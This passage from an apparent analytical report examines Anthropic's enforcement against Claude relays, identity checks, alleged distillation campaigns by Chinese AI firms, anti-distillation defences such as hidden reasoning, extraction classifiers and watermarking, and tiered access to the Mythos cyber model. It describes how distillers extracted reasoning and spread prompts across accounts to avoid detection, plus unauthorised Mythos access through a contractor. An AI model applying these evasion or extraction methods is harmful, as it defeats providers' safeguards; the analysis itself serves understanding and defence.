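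The policy also forbids banned users from returning through another account, and forbids anyone else from giving them access. Nobody may provide access that violates Anthropic's rules on supported regions, even to the end users of another product.

Much of this was already a breach of contract. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) forbade customers to share their logins or resell the service, and the commercial terms allow resale only with Anthropic's express approval. The usage policy covers more people, because it applies to anyone who sends a request to Claude, including customers of cloud companies and authorised resellers, and end users of products built on the model. An intermediary that finds a relay among its customers can therefore cite a rule that plainly forbids relaying. But relay operators already knew they were unwelcome, and a clearer ban does not help Anthropic find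 them.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) describes the rules on location and ownership that took effect the same day. People and businesses in unsupported areas and overseas companies controlled from those areas are ineligible. The test is again control, so the London company in the first example would remain ineligible. Access from an unsupported area or unauthorised resale can lead to an identity check.

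Anthropic can respond to a suspected violation by warning the user or slowing the account before closing it. This gives Anthropic time to investigate, but it also lets a relay use up the access it has paid for in the meantime.

### How much rule-breakers pay Anthropic

In listing documents filed on 26 October 2026, Anthropic estimated that customers it had found breaking its rules brought in 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. Press accounts differ on which rules the estimate covers. Sostav mentions unauthorised resale and use in unsupported countries. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* refers to customers who violated the terms of service, and says these probably include AI laboratories that trained their own models on Claude's answers.

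EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026), which reports on the amended filing of 2 November, gives the broadest description of the estimate, saying it covers customers whom Anthropic identified as violating its usage policies or commercial terms. This is compatible with the other two accounts, since resale, use from a refused region and distillation all violate those policies or terms. But the estimate would then also include a customer in a permitted country who used Claude for fraud, so it is a poor measure of how much refused users spend on Claude.

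The true share of revenue from rule-breaking could be higher or lower than the estimate. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic says the estimate may change as it discovers activity it had missed. But the estimate appears to count revenue by customer, so it may include permitted work by a company that broke a rule in only part of its business.

Anthropic records revenue as it provides the service, so the longer it takes to discover a violation, the more revenue it earns from that customer. EconoTimes reports third-quarter revenue of $16.956 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. If rule-breakers also accounted for 5 to 7% of revenue in that quarter, they brought in about $850 million to $1.19 billion, which is more than the operating loss. Without them the loss would have been greater, unless Anthropic had saved as much on computing.

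Anthropic's incentive to delay enforcement varies by violation. A relay that takes $4,000 worth of tokens from a $200 subscription may cost Anthropic more to serve than it pays, and one that uses a stolen card may pay nothing. Anthropic also buys more expensive short-term computing capacity when demand exceeds its supply, so heavy users on cheap plans can be especially costly. It therefore has a good commercial reason to ban these accounts quickly, but much less reason to hurry when a subsidiary of a refused company pays the full API price every month and causes no trouble.

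Anthropic warned investors that stricter enforcement could reduce revenue and slow its growth, though it could not say when or by how much. Companies include such risk warnings partly to protect themselves from later complaints, and Anthropic did not forecast that it would lose the whole 5 to 7%. Some banned customers may return through replacement accounts and start paying again.

Anthropic expects the share to shrink. A lower figure next year would be hard to interpret, because it could mean fewer customers break the rules or more rule-breakers avoid detection. Better detection could also raise the figure for a while. Outsiders would learn more if Anthropic also published how long a rule-breaking account typically lasts, since a relay's profit depends on it.

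### Why an accurate test can flag many innocent customers

Closing accounts sooner usually means acting on weaker evidence, which leads to more mistakes. As an invented example, suppose Anthropic has 1,000,000 accounts, 3% of which belong to rule-breakers, and a test that catches 90% of those accounts and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Accounts | Flagged by the test |
|---|---|---|
| Break the rules | 30,000 | 27,000 |
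| Follow the rules | 970,000 | 19,400 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 46,400 |

The test wrongly flags only one innocent account in 50, but there are 32 times as many innocent accounts as rule-breaking ones, so about 42% of the flagged accounts (19,400 out of 46,400) are innocent. The test also misses 3,000 rule-breaking accounts.

Anthropic could flag fewer innocent customers by testing only accounts that already look suspicious. Suppose it picks out 50,000 accounts, of which 30% break the rules. The same test would then flag 13,500 rule-breakers and 700 innocent customers, so only about 5% of the flagged accounts would be innocent. But half of the 30,000 rule-breakers are outside this group and would never be tested. Selective checks therefore miss more rule-breakers, and they work only if Anthropic has good evidence for choosing which accounts to test.

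The harm to the innocent customers depends on Anthropic's next step. Most of them lose only a few minutes and some privacy if it asks for a document, but they may lose access in the middle of their work if it closes their accounts. A document check can also give the wrong result. The Chinese citizen in Toronto may prove who she is and remain under suspicion because of her passport, while the person in Cambodia who opened an account for a relay passes easily.

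### Closed accounts and appeals

Users reported new identity requests in posts dated 11 November, according to EconoTimes. One subscriber said Anthropic had accepted a Chinese passport but later withdrew access. Another described passing a check on 31 October, then facing a second review on 12 November and losing the account. Some had paid for Claude for a year or more, and some said the checks interrupted their programming work. Others kept their access after a check with a Chinese passport.

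The differing outcomes suggest that a Chinese passport alone does not lead to a ban. They do not show whether Anthropic treated these people correctly, because that depends on where they lived, which EconoTimes does not report. A subscriber living in China is ineligible however long she has paid, but one living in Toronto has a good complaint. People who lose an account are also more likely to post about it than people who pass a check. By 12 November Anthropic had not published how many checks it had made or how many accounts it had closed, so nobody outside the company could work out an error rate.

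Anyone who fails a check can try again several times and then contact Anthropic. Many failures have simple causes, such as a blurred photograph or a wrong registration number. But some users reported that they couldn't change the type of document they had selected, and that support pages kept redirecting them.

According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, the holder of a closed account can still log in and fill out an appeal form. A notice on that page says replies are taking longer than normal, and Anthropic gives no deadline. In the meantime, a banned individual can delete the account or export its data, although Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. If Anthropic pauses a whole organisation, a member whose own account is in good standing can request a review.

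These arrangements help someone who wants to recover old conversations more than someone who needs Claude for work the next morning. A slow appeal also hurts an honest customer more than a relay, which can switch to another account while it waits.

A wrongly excluded customer can't expect compensation either. Under its consumer terms of October 2025, Anthropic accepts no liability for suspending a user's access and may do so without notice. Under its commercial terms, it also accepts no liability for a suspension, but it promises reasonable efforts to notify the customer in writing and to restore the service once the customer has fixed the problem. Anthropic loses the customer's payments, which gives it some reason to avoid mistakes with large accounts, but a single subscriber has much less bargaining power.

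### Privacy and people without the right documents

The checks require users to trust Persona with biometric data as well as a photograph. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that the company collects templates of facial geometry. If these are stolen, users cannot change their faces as they would a password. The checks also attach a legal name to an account whose conversations may concern an illness, a legal dispute or a confidential project.

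Anthropic replies that Persona holds the document and selfie, and that its own staff can look at them when necessary, for example to review an appeal, but do not copy or store them. It says it does not train models on the data or share it for marketing, and that its contracts limit how its partners may use the data. It will disclose the data when a valid legal process requires it.

These promises address the fear that Anthropic will exploit the data commercially. They can't prevent a break-in at Persona or a government demand for the data, and the damage from either would depend partly on how long Persona keeps the records. Anthropic says it sets that period but does not give its length on the help page. In the earlier version of the page, the company also said that Persona must delete the data within the limits Anthropic set. The 30 August version omits that sentence, although the duty may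 still exist in the contract or the privacy policy.

Anthropic says it uses verification data only to confirm who somebody is, but it allows its partners to use the data for fraud prevention too. That could include comparing one user's details with other people's records. Such comparisons might expose a relay that uses the same face for many accounts, but a user worried about biometric databases would object to them.

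Anthropic handles age checks differently. *Age assurance on Claude* says that Anthropic never sees the user's document or image and receives only a pass or a fail. Anthropic could use the same arrangement to confirm that an account holder is a real person, and some proposed credentials would prove such facts without revealing a name. But Anthropic would then have less evidence for settling appeals or recognising banned users who return, unless the outside company running the checks did this for it.

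Some permitted users may not have the right documents. Anthropic requires a physical, undamaged government document with a photograph, and rejects digital driving licences and temporary paper documents. Someone waiting for a replacement passport could therefore fail the check despite living in a supported country and following every rule. Anthropic invites people who can't verify themselves to contact it, so it may be able to resolve some cases individually. Switching to a competitor may not help. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says that the company also asks some users for government identification and cannot make exceptions.

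## Copying a refused model through its outputs

A company that passes a passport check, or buys access from a relay, can still save Claude's answers and use them to train its own model. By September 2026, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese AI companies of doing this.

### How distillation works

A developer first sends the stronger model many tasks and saves its answers. It then trains its own model to reproduce them, which is called supervised fine-tuning. A language model writes by giving each possible next token a probability. Suppose the stronger model is Claude, and it begins a program by checking that a file exists, but the developer's model gives that opening a probability of only 5%. Training adjusts the developer's model's weights to raise that probability. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so a rise from 5% to 60% cuts the error from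 about 3.0 to 0.5. After many adjustments across varied tasks, the model should also include file checks when it writes programs that were not in its training data.

A developer copying a model wants its reasoning as well as its final answers. Claude works through hard problems in writing before it responds, and The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic considers transcripts of this reasoning the most valuable data for distillation. A correct answer to a mathematics problem teaches a model little about solving other problems, while the transcript shows which approaches Claude tried and how it noticed a mistake.

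The developer can also use Claude as a grader. Suppose its own model makes eight attempts at converting a program to another language, and Claude scores each one out of ten. Training then makes the approaches behind the high scores more likely. This form of reinforcement learning can teach the model a skill without Claude ever showing it a solution. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that a weak model can check that 1 + 2 = 3, but judging whether a converted program still works in every detail takes a very capable one. CNAS adds that developers also use stronger models to invent training tasks and remove errors from training data.

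Neither method requires permanent access. A banned developer keeps the answers it has already saved. Grading requires access for longer, because the developer's model keeps producing new attempts to score, but the developer can train its own grader on Claude's scores and then stop using Claude. Other companies may not need access to Claude at all, because, as CNAS warns, once one Chinese developer has improved its model this way, others can distil from that model.

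A copy goes out of date as the provider releases new models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that when Anthropic released a new model during a copying campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A rival that wants to keep pace has to copy each new model, which gives the provider another chance to catch it.

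### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million request-answer pairs through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The three companies had mostly bought access from relays.

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought, by Anthropic's account | Evidence Anthropic names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
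| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Programming, use of software tools, and image recognition | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and use of software tools | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

Metadata is the information that accompanies a request, such as the time it was sent and the software that sent it. Anthropic also compared internet addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions.

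The evidence comes from Anthropic, which described the matches but did not publish the records behind them, so outsiders can't test other explanations. Employees trying out a competitor's product could account for a few thousand exchanges, though hardly for 13 million. Anthropic also competes with these companies, and it used the same announcement to argue for restricting chip exports to China.

Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. When the US government made similar accusations in April, the Chinese embassy in Washington called them "pure slander", Uren (2026) reports in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*.

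In the June letter to US lawmakers, Anthropic also accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen, of generating 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, Uren writes. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to hold back Chinese technology and said the whole industry uses distillation. The industry does use distillation, as Anthropic also says, but that does not answer the charge about fraudulent accounts. Anthropic accused SenseTime as well in September.

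The September report raised the figure for Alibaba to more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. This period overlaps with that of the June letter, so the two totals should not be added together. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that every request carried a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning, and that Alibaba then used the transcripts for supervised training of three versions of its Qwen model.

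Anthropic is no longer the only source for the general accusation, although it remains the only source for its own numbers. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that on 8 September the FBI and two other US agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies, including all four above. On 30 September, OpenAI announced that it had disrupted a similar campaign involving more than 15,000 users and linked its core to Moonshot. However, the agencies may have relied partly on what the accusing companies told them, and OpenAI has the same commercial interest as Anthropic.

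### Why limits on single accounts miss the copying

In the February campaigns, accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each (16 million divided by 24,000). A new customer on the lowest usage tier Ansari describes, which allows 50 requests a minute, could make that many in under 14 minutes. The next table gives the averages for other campaigns, using the account numbers Anthropic reported.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
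|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 26 |
| Moonshot, forwarded customer requests, ten days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 |
| Zhipu, ten days | 770,609 | 273 | 280 |
| Alibaba, busiest day in the September report | Nearly 3 million | 3,500 | 860 |

A programmer can send Claude 26 requests in a morning, so a daily limit low enough to stop the first campaign would make the product useless to paying customers. Stopping Moonshot would require an even lower limit. A limit might have caught the busiest Alibaba accounts, but some businesses send far more than 860 requests a day for legitimate reasons.

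Averages can also hide very active accounts. Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts for the 3.4 million exchanges in the February case, an average of at least 3,400 each, or five times the overall average. The accounts were of several types and reached Claude by several routes, which made it harder to see that they were connected.

Tighter limits would mainly increase the number of accounts a distiller needs. If Anthropic had halved what each account could do in the February campaigns, the three companies would have needed 48,000 accounts instead of 24,000. At $20 an account, the invented price used earlier for relays, the extra 24,000 would have cost $480,000. That might deter a university laboratory, but probably not a company that trains large AI models.

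### Finding a campaign across accounts

Because each account can look normal, Anthropic searches for connections between accounts. One sign is a shared payment method. Two accounts on one card may belong to a married couple, but 200 probably have a single operator. Anthropic also saw DeepSeek's accounts send synchronised traffic, which suggested that software was spreading one job across them.

Prompts can also connect accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. One such request is unremarkable, but if hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow skill, somebody is probably collecting training data. In Alibaba's case, according to Exame, more than 3,500 accounts used the same fixed instruction, which let Anthropic treat them as one campaign.

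Relays weaken these signs by mixing distillation with other work. Suppose a company sends 20,000 similar prompts a day from 500 accounts, 40 from each. Anthropic should find these accounts quickly, because they send nothing else. Now suppose the company buys access from a relay that spreads the same prompts across 10,000 accounts, each of which also sends 40 ordinary requests a day from other customers. Only two of each account's 42 daily requests are then suspicious. A test that judges accounts one at a time will probably miss them, but a search across the whole platform can still find all 20,000.

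Payment records also become less informative. They may link the 10,000 accounts to the same relay, but not to the company behind the suspicious prompts. Anthropic can still close the accounts because it forbids relays. The choice is harder with a lawful service such as OpenRouter, which gives software developers one connection to many companies' models. CNAS notes that OpenRouter can present its own credentials to the provider and doesn't have to reveal who sent a request. Closing OpenRouter's account would cut off many permitted customers.

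A distiller can also divide its work between providers and cloud companies, so that each sees only part of the campaign. Amazon promises its cloud customers that it will not share their prompts and answers with the companies that developed the models. This protects a hospital's patient records, but it also means Anthropic can't look for repeated prompts in Amazon customers' prompts. Companies could compare warning signs without exchanging customers' text, although legal uncertainty has slowed this.

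A company can also collect data without repetitive prompts by forwarding its own customers' requests to the model it wants to copy. According to Infobae, Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly did this with Claude, and Moonshot showed its customers Claude's answers as if its own Kimi model had written them. Because real people wrote these requests, the prompts would vary as much as those of Anthropic's permitted customers. To detect the copying, Anthropic would have to rely on the accounts, the network connections or attempts to extract Claude's reasoning.

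The other way to collect Claude's outputs is to buy conversations that somebody else has already had with it. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes this as much harder to stop than direct collection. The buyer may never have had an account that Anthropic could close. Nobody has proven that relays sell their logs on a large scale, but if they do, Anthropic can make those logs less useful only by changing what Claude returns.

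### Hiding the reasoning

The most direct change is to withhold Claude's reasoning. Many American developers hide their models' reasoning or show only a summary, so an ordinary log contains little of it. Withholding it also leaves honest users with less information, for example when a programmer wants to know why Claude deleted a file.

Hidden reasoning can still leak if a distiller tricks the model into repeating it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) describes new measures against this, and KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* explains how they work. API accounts opened since 31 August can no longer alter certain earlier parts of a conversation with two of the newest models. Older Claude models, which have weaker protection, can no longer read reasoning that newer ones produced. Two classifiers, which are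 programs that sort requests, also look for attempts to extract the reasoning and block them.

Anthropic says these measures reduced the amount of reasoning that distillers extracted by 90 to 99%, or a factor of 10 to 100. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* adds that on some days the amount was too small to measure. If the reduction is real, it is large enough to matter to a company that needs millions of transcripts. But no independent auditor has confirmed it, and Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so any undetected extraction would make the reduction look larger than it is. Anthropic also says it has not yet faced a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to bypass the new defences, and it expects the contest to continue.

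The 99% fall also covers only extracted reasoning. A distiller can still save Claude's final answers and finished programs, and can still ask for scores. Grading is particularly hard to prevent this way, because the useful output may be a single number that the customer is entitled to see. The amount a rival can learn therefore probably falls by less than 99%.

Anthropic puts the rate of false alarms below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. If that rate applies to individual requests, a software company that sends 100,000 a day could have up to 100 wrongly blocked. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests so that repeated attempts cost the distiller money, which means a wrongly blocked customer may pay without getting an answer. Some developers also had to update products they had built on Claude,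 and Anthropic lost the revenue from trillions of tokens of paid traffic that it turned away.

### Marking text and making it less useful for training

A provider can also mark its model's text so that training on it leaves a trace. In one common design, the provider uses a secret rule that depends on the preceding text to split the possible next tokens in half, and makes the model slightly favour one half. Readers should not notice this preference, but a rival model trained on enough of the text may pick up some of it.

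Suppose the provider collects 100,000 tokens from a suspect model. If none of the model's training data was marked, about 50,000 tokens should come from the favoured halves, with a standard deviation of about 158. A count of 51,000 would be more than six standard deviations above the expected number. If the tokens are independent, chance would produce such a result less than once in a billion tests. Even a preference of 51% to 49% is therefore easy to detect with enough text.

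Finding the mark in a rival's model doesn't prove that the rival used fraudulent accounts, because people publish Claude's answers on websites, and a developer who trains on public web pages could pick up the mark there. A distiller can also weaken the mark by having another model reword the answers or by mixing them with unmarked text. The test works only after the rival has trained its model, which is too late to prevent the copying, though the result can still support an accusation.

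Marking gives honest users worse output if it pushes the model towards a worse word. The provider can reduce this risk by favouring a token only where several would do equally well, but this leaves fewer places to put the mark. Code is especially hard to mark because often only one token is correct, and it is among the outputs that distillers want most.

A provider can also try to make its text less useful for training. It could leave steps out of an explanation, or choose, from several equally good wordings, the one a smaller model would learn least from. In February Anthropic said it was developing safeguards of this general kind that would not make Claude worse for legitimate customers. That will be difficult, because a clear explanation helps both a student and someone using it to train a model. The provider could degrade only the answers to suspicious accounts. Most customers would then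 notice no difference, but a customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers without knowing why, whereas a customer whose account is closed can appeal.

Anthropic's figure of 90 to 99% doesn't measure how well marking or degraded text would work. The closest evidence from practice concerns Zhipu, a Chinese company also known as Z.ai. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable 5, found that the safeguards degraded its results, and switched to an older Claude model and another company's model. This suggests that degraded outputs can discourage a distiller. It also shows why protecting only the newest model is not enough, since an older one may still be more capable than the distiller's own.

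### How much distillation contributes to rival models

Anthropic claims that the rapid progress of the three companies it accused in February depends "in significant part" on American models. CNAS broadly agrees, citing an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens for the supervised training of its reasoning model, R1. CNAS concludes that even a third of the extracted tokens would exceed this by orders of magnitude.

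An equal split would give each company 50 to 133 billion tokens, or about 8 to 21 times R1's total, which is closer to one order of magnitude than several. But DeepSeek made less than 1% of the exchanges. If those were of average length, it collected only about 1.4 to 3.6 billion tokens, which is less than R1's supervised training data. The February figures therefore support CNAS's argument much better for MiniMax and Moonshot than for DeepSeek.

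Anthropic's September report strengthens the argument. It attributes more than 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, about 80 times the February total. At the same average length, these would contain roughly 110 to 300 billion tokens. But token count is a poor guide to value. A million similar programming exercises may teach a model less than a thousand well-chosen ones, and a long request may consist mostly of the customer's own code.

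CNAS also argues that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market would not run such large campaigns unless the results justified the expense. This is reasonable, but relays sell access so cheaply that even a slight improvement to a model could justify a campaign. CNAS also cites remarks by Chinese researchers about their industry's reliance on shortcuts, and a limited study in which Epoch AI found that distillation meaningfully improved models on specific tests. It adds that China has a less developed industry for producing expert training data, so its developers may get such data from American models instead.

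CNAS acknowledges that outsiders cannot measure how much distillation improves Chinese models. To do so, they would have to train the same model twice, once with distilled data and once without. They have neither the original model nor the data, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models does not settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than in abstract puzzles. This pattern would appear if Chinese companies had copied the skills that are easiest to extract, but also if they had concentrated on the skills that customers pay for.

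In a White House memo of 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, he wrote that distillation could let foreign companies offer far cheaper products that seem to match American ones on certain tests. This is a weaker claim than saying that distillation produces an equal model, because a model can do well on a few tests and still be much less reliable in ordinary use.

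Kratsios promised to share information with American AI companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The memo stated policy but imposed no sanctions, as The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* notes. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which supports sanctions, concedes that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any particular company. The September disclosures did not change this, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*.

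Tom Uren, who writes a newsletter on cybersecurity policy, accepts that distillation is valuable but doubts that the US government can stop it. He expected the promised measures to make some difference at first, but thought Chinese companies would overcome them because the technology is so valuable. In July he added that distillation is a by-product of the relay market, where other customers' use would keep producing logs even if no AI company ordered a distillation campaign. He considers penalties against particular companies more promising, but expects the government to avoid them because it fears damaging relations with Beijing.

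Uren thinks restricting chip exports is the government's most effective tool, and he criticises the White House for leaving it out of the memo. He points out that DeepSeek's V4 model was late after a failed attempt to train it on Huawei's chips, and that DeepSeek itself estimated the model was three to six months behind the best ones. Distilled data evidently did not remove the need for good hardware, which also counts against distillation as the main explanation for Chinese progress.

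Anthropic's October results challenge part of Uren's argument. If Anthropic is right, a provider can sharply reduce the most valuable form of copying without closing the relay market, because it controls what the relays receive, and they can't sell logs of Claude's reasoning if Anthropic doesn't reveal it. But protecting one company's models may send distillers to another's. IBTimes UK, citing The Information, reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for their latest models after Anthropic tightened its defences. The report is based on anonymous sources, and the companies have not confirmed it. OpenAI also traces the campaign it disrupted to July, before Anthropic's new restrictions began, so those restrictions can't be the only reason for the interest in OpenAI's models.

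The new defences could eventually provide better evidence of how much distillation contributes to Chinese models' progress. If the models improved more slowly after their developers lost access to Claude's reasoning, that would suggest they had depended on it. If they kept improving at the same rate, they might have needed it less than Anthropic claims, or the developers might have switched to OpenAI's models. Researchers could only tell which by knowing how much reasoning the developers were still extracting from all the leading American models, which no single provider can see.

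## Models released only to chosen partners: Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic sells most Claude models to anyone its rules do not exclude, so it has to look for relays and distillers among its ordinary customers. It can avoid much of this search by releasing a model only to partner organisations it has chosen in advance. In a restricted release like this, the provider sets conditions on how partners may use the model and often offers everyone else a second version with stronger safeguards.

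Releasing a model only to chosen partners reverses the regional case, in which applicants get in unless Anthropic finds a reason to refuse them. A genuine passport may be enough for an ordinary account, but it does not show that its holder maintains critical software. Bulk accounts and false names are therefore much less useful. The main danger comes from people who already have legitimate access to the model, such as partners' employees and the provider's own contractors.

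### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available because it was worried about the model's skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker break into software or disrupt it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any computer running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. Anthropic said the model found nearly all of these vulnerabilities without human guidance.

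After finding a flaw, defenders must write a patch, test it and get people to install it, while attackers need only one flaw that somebody has not yet patched. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread before long and wanted defenders to start first. It also lacked safeguards that could reliably block the model's most dangerous outputs, and planned to refine its safeguards on a less capable model.

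Most of the evidence came from Anthropic, which gains from describing its product as extraordinarily powerful. However, Anthropic says the maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and the Linux kernel had already patched the flaws it described, and outsiders can check this claim.

### Whom Anthropic admitted, and on what terms

The chosen organisations joined Project Glasswing. Anthropic named 11 launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

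Partners could use Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own and open-source code and to test their systems' defences. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It asked partners to share what they learned as far as they could, and promised to publish its own findings within 90 days. Partners could reach the model directly or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft as intermediaries.

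In June, about 150 organisations joined the roughly 50 initial partners. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the new partners came from 15 countries and from industries such as power, healthcare and communications, but that Anthropic declined to name them. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access. Withholding partners' names makes it harder for thieves to choose a target, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether Anthropic chose well.

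### The report that outsiders were using the model

On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using Mythos Preview without permission. The group's members met in a private online channel devoted to unreleased AI models. According to The Next Web, they gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration as proof.

According to Bloomberg's account, summarised by Fortune (2026), the group got in by combining the access of a member who worked for a contractor to Anthropic with information from an earlier leak about Anthropic's practices. Bloomberg reported that the group had used the model continuously since its release, still had access, and had not used it for cyberattacks.

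Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through the computer environment of one of its suppliers. It said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or extended beyond that environment. It did not confirm how long the group had been using the model or what the group had done with it.

None of these accounts includes the outcome of the investigation, whether and when Anthropic cut the group off, or whether anyone else had used the same route. The claim that the group attacked nobody should also be treated with caution, because screenshots and a demonstration can prove that people have access but not how they used it earlier.

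If Bloomberg was right, the refusal failed on the first day and the group still had access two weeks later. The group did not need to pass an identity check or get onto the partner list, because one member already had a job that brought them close to the model. But nobody reported that the group had obtained the weights, so Anthropic could still end the access once it found out how the group was getting in.

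### How the risk grows with the list

Each new partner adds employees who may use the model, suppliers who can access the partner's systems, and credentials that somebody could steal or share. Small risks at each partner can therefore add up to a large one for the provider.

Suppose, as an invented example, that Anthropic has 50 partners and each has a 1% chance of leaking access in a given year. If the leaks are independent, the chance that no partner leaks access that year is 0.99^50, or about 61%, so the chance of at least one leak is about 39%.

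| Partners | Yearly chance of a leak at each | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 39% |
| 200 | 1% | 87% |
| 200 | 0.25% | 39% |

With 200 partners, roughly the size of Glasswing after June, each partner would have to be four times as safe to keep the overall risk unchanged. This is a good reason to demand more of new partners than of the first ones. The calculation leaves out Anthropic's own contractors, although the reported breach came through one of them.

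Real leaks are unlikely to be fully independent, because partners may share a cloud company or contractor. In an extreme case, all 50 partners rely on one supplier, and a leak can happen only there. If that supplier has a 1% chance of a leak, the overall chance is also 1%, but one leak could expose every partner's access.

The harm from a leak depends on how long it lasts and what the leaked account can do, and Anthropic's later rules are meant to limit both. A stolen login that works for an hour does little harm, but an attacker could collect many vulnerabilities over a few months of undetected use.

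### A public model and three levels of access

In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class as Mythos, shortly before a US government order interrupted access to it. According to teiss, an Anthropic manager told Reuters that when someone asked Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities in software, it refused and the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Mythos users could upgrade to Mythos 5, which lacked these safeguards. The arrangement continues with the newest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes as the same underlying model.

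On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had offered vetted security teams weaker safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers.

| Tier | Who can join | Work it adds | Maximum number of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, checking vulnerabilities | No default limit |
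| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised simulated attacks and the tools for them | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations only | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids | 25 |

All three tiers include Mythos models. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier. If all of the roughly 200 organisations moved and filled their places, up to 5,000 people would have Anthropic's least restricted access for security work.

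Anthropic tested the tiers by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten tasks that required it to plan and carry out multistage cyber operations, with five attempts at each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that without approved access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 of the 50.

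Based on these results, a thief would gain far more from a Red Team login than from a Defense login. The test is small, and Anthropic ran it itself. It also does not measure how often the safeguards block legitimate defensive work, because the tasks were complete attack operations, which Defense Access is not meant to cover.

Anthropic asks for stronger security for more valuable logins. A Defense organisation must use a second login factor and, at least every seven days, replace the keys its software uses to reach Claude. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will no longer accept long-lived keys at this tier. Red Team applicants must also have background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network connections. Short-lived keys reduce the damage from theft because a stolen key soon expires, but they do little against a dishonest employee who can keep getting new ones.

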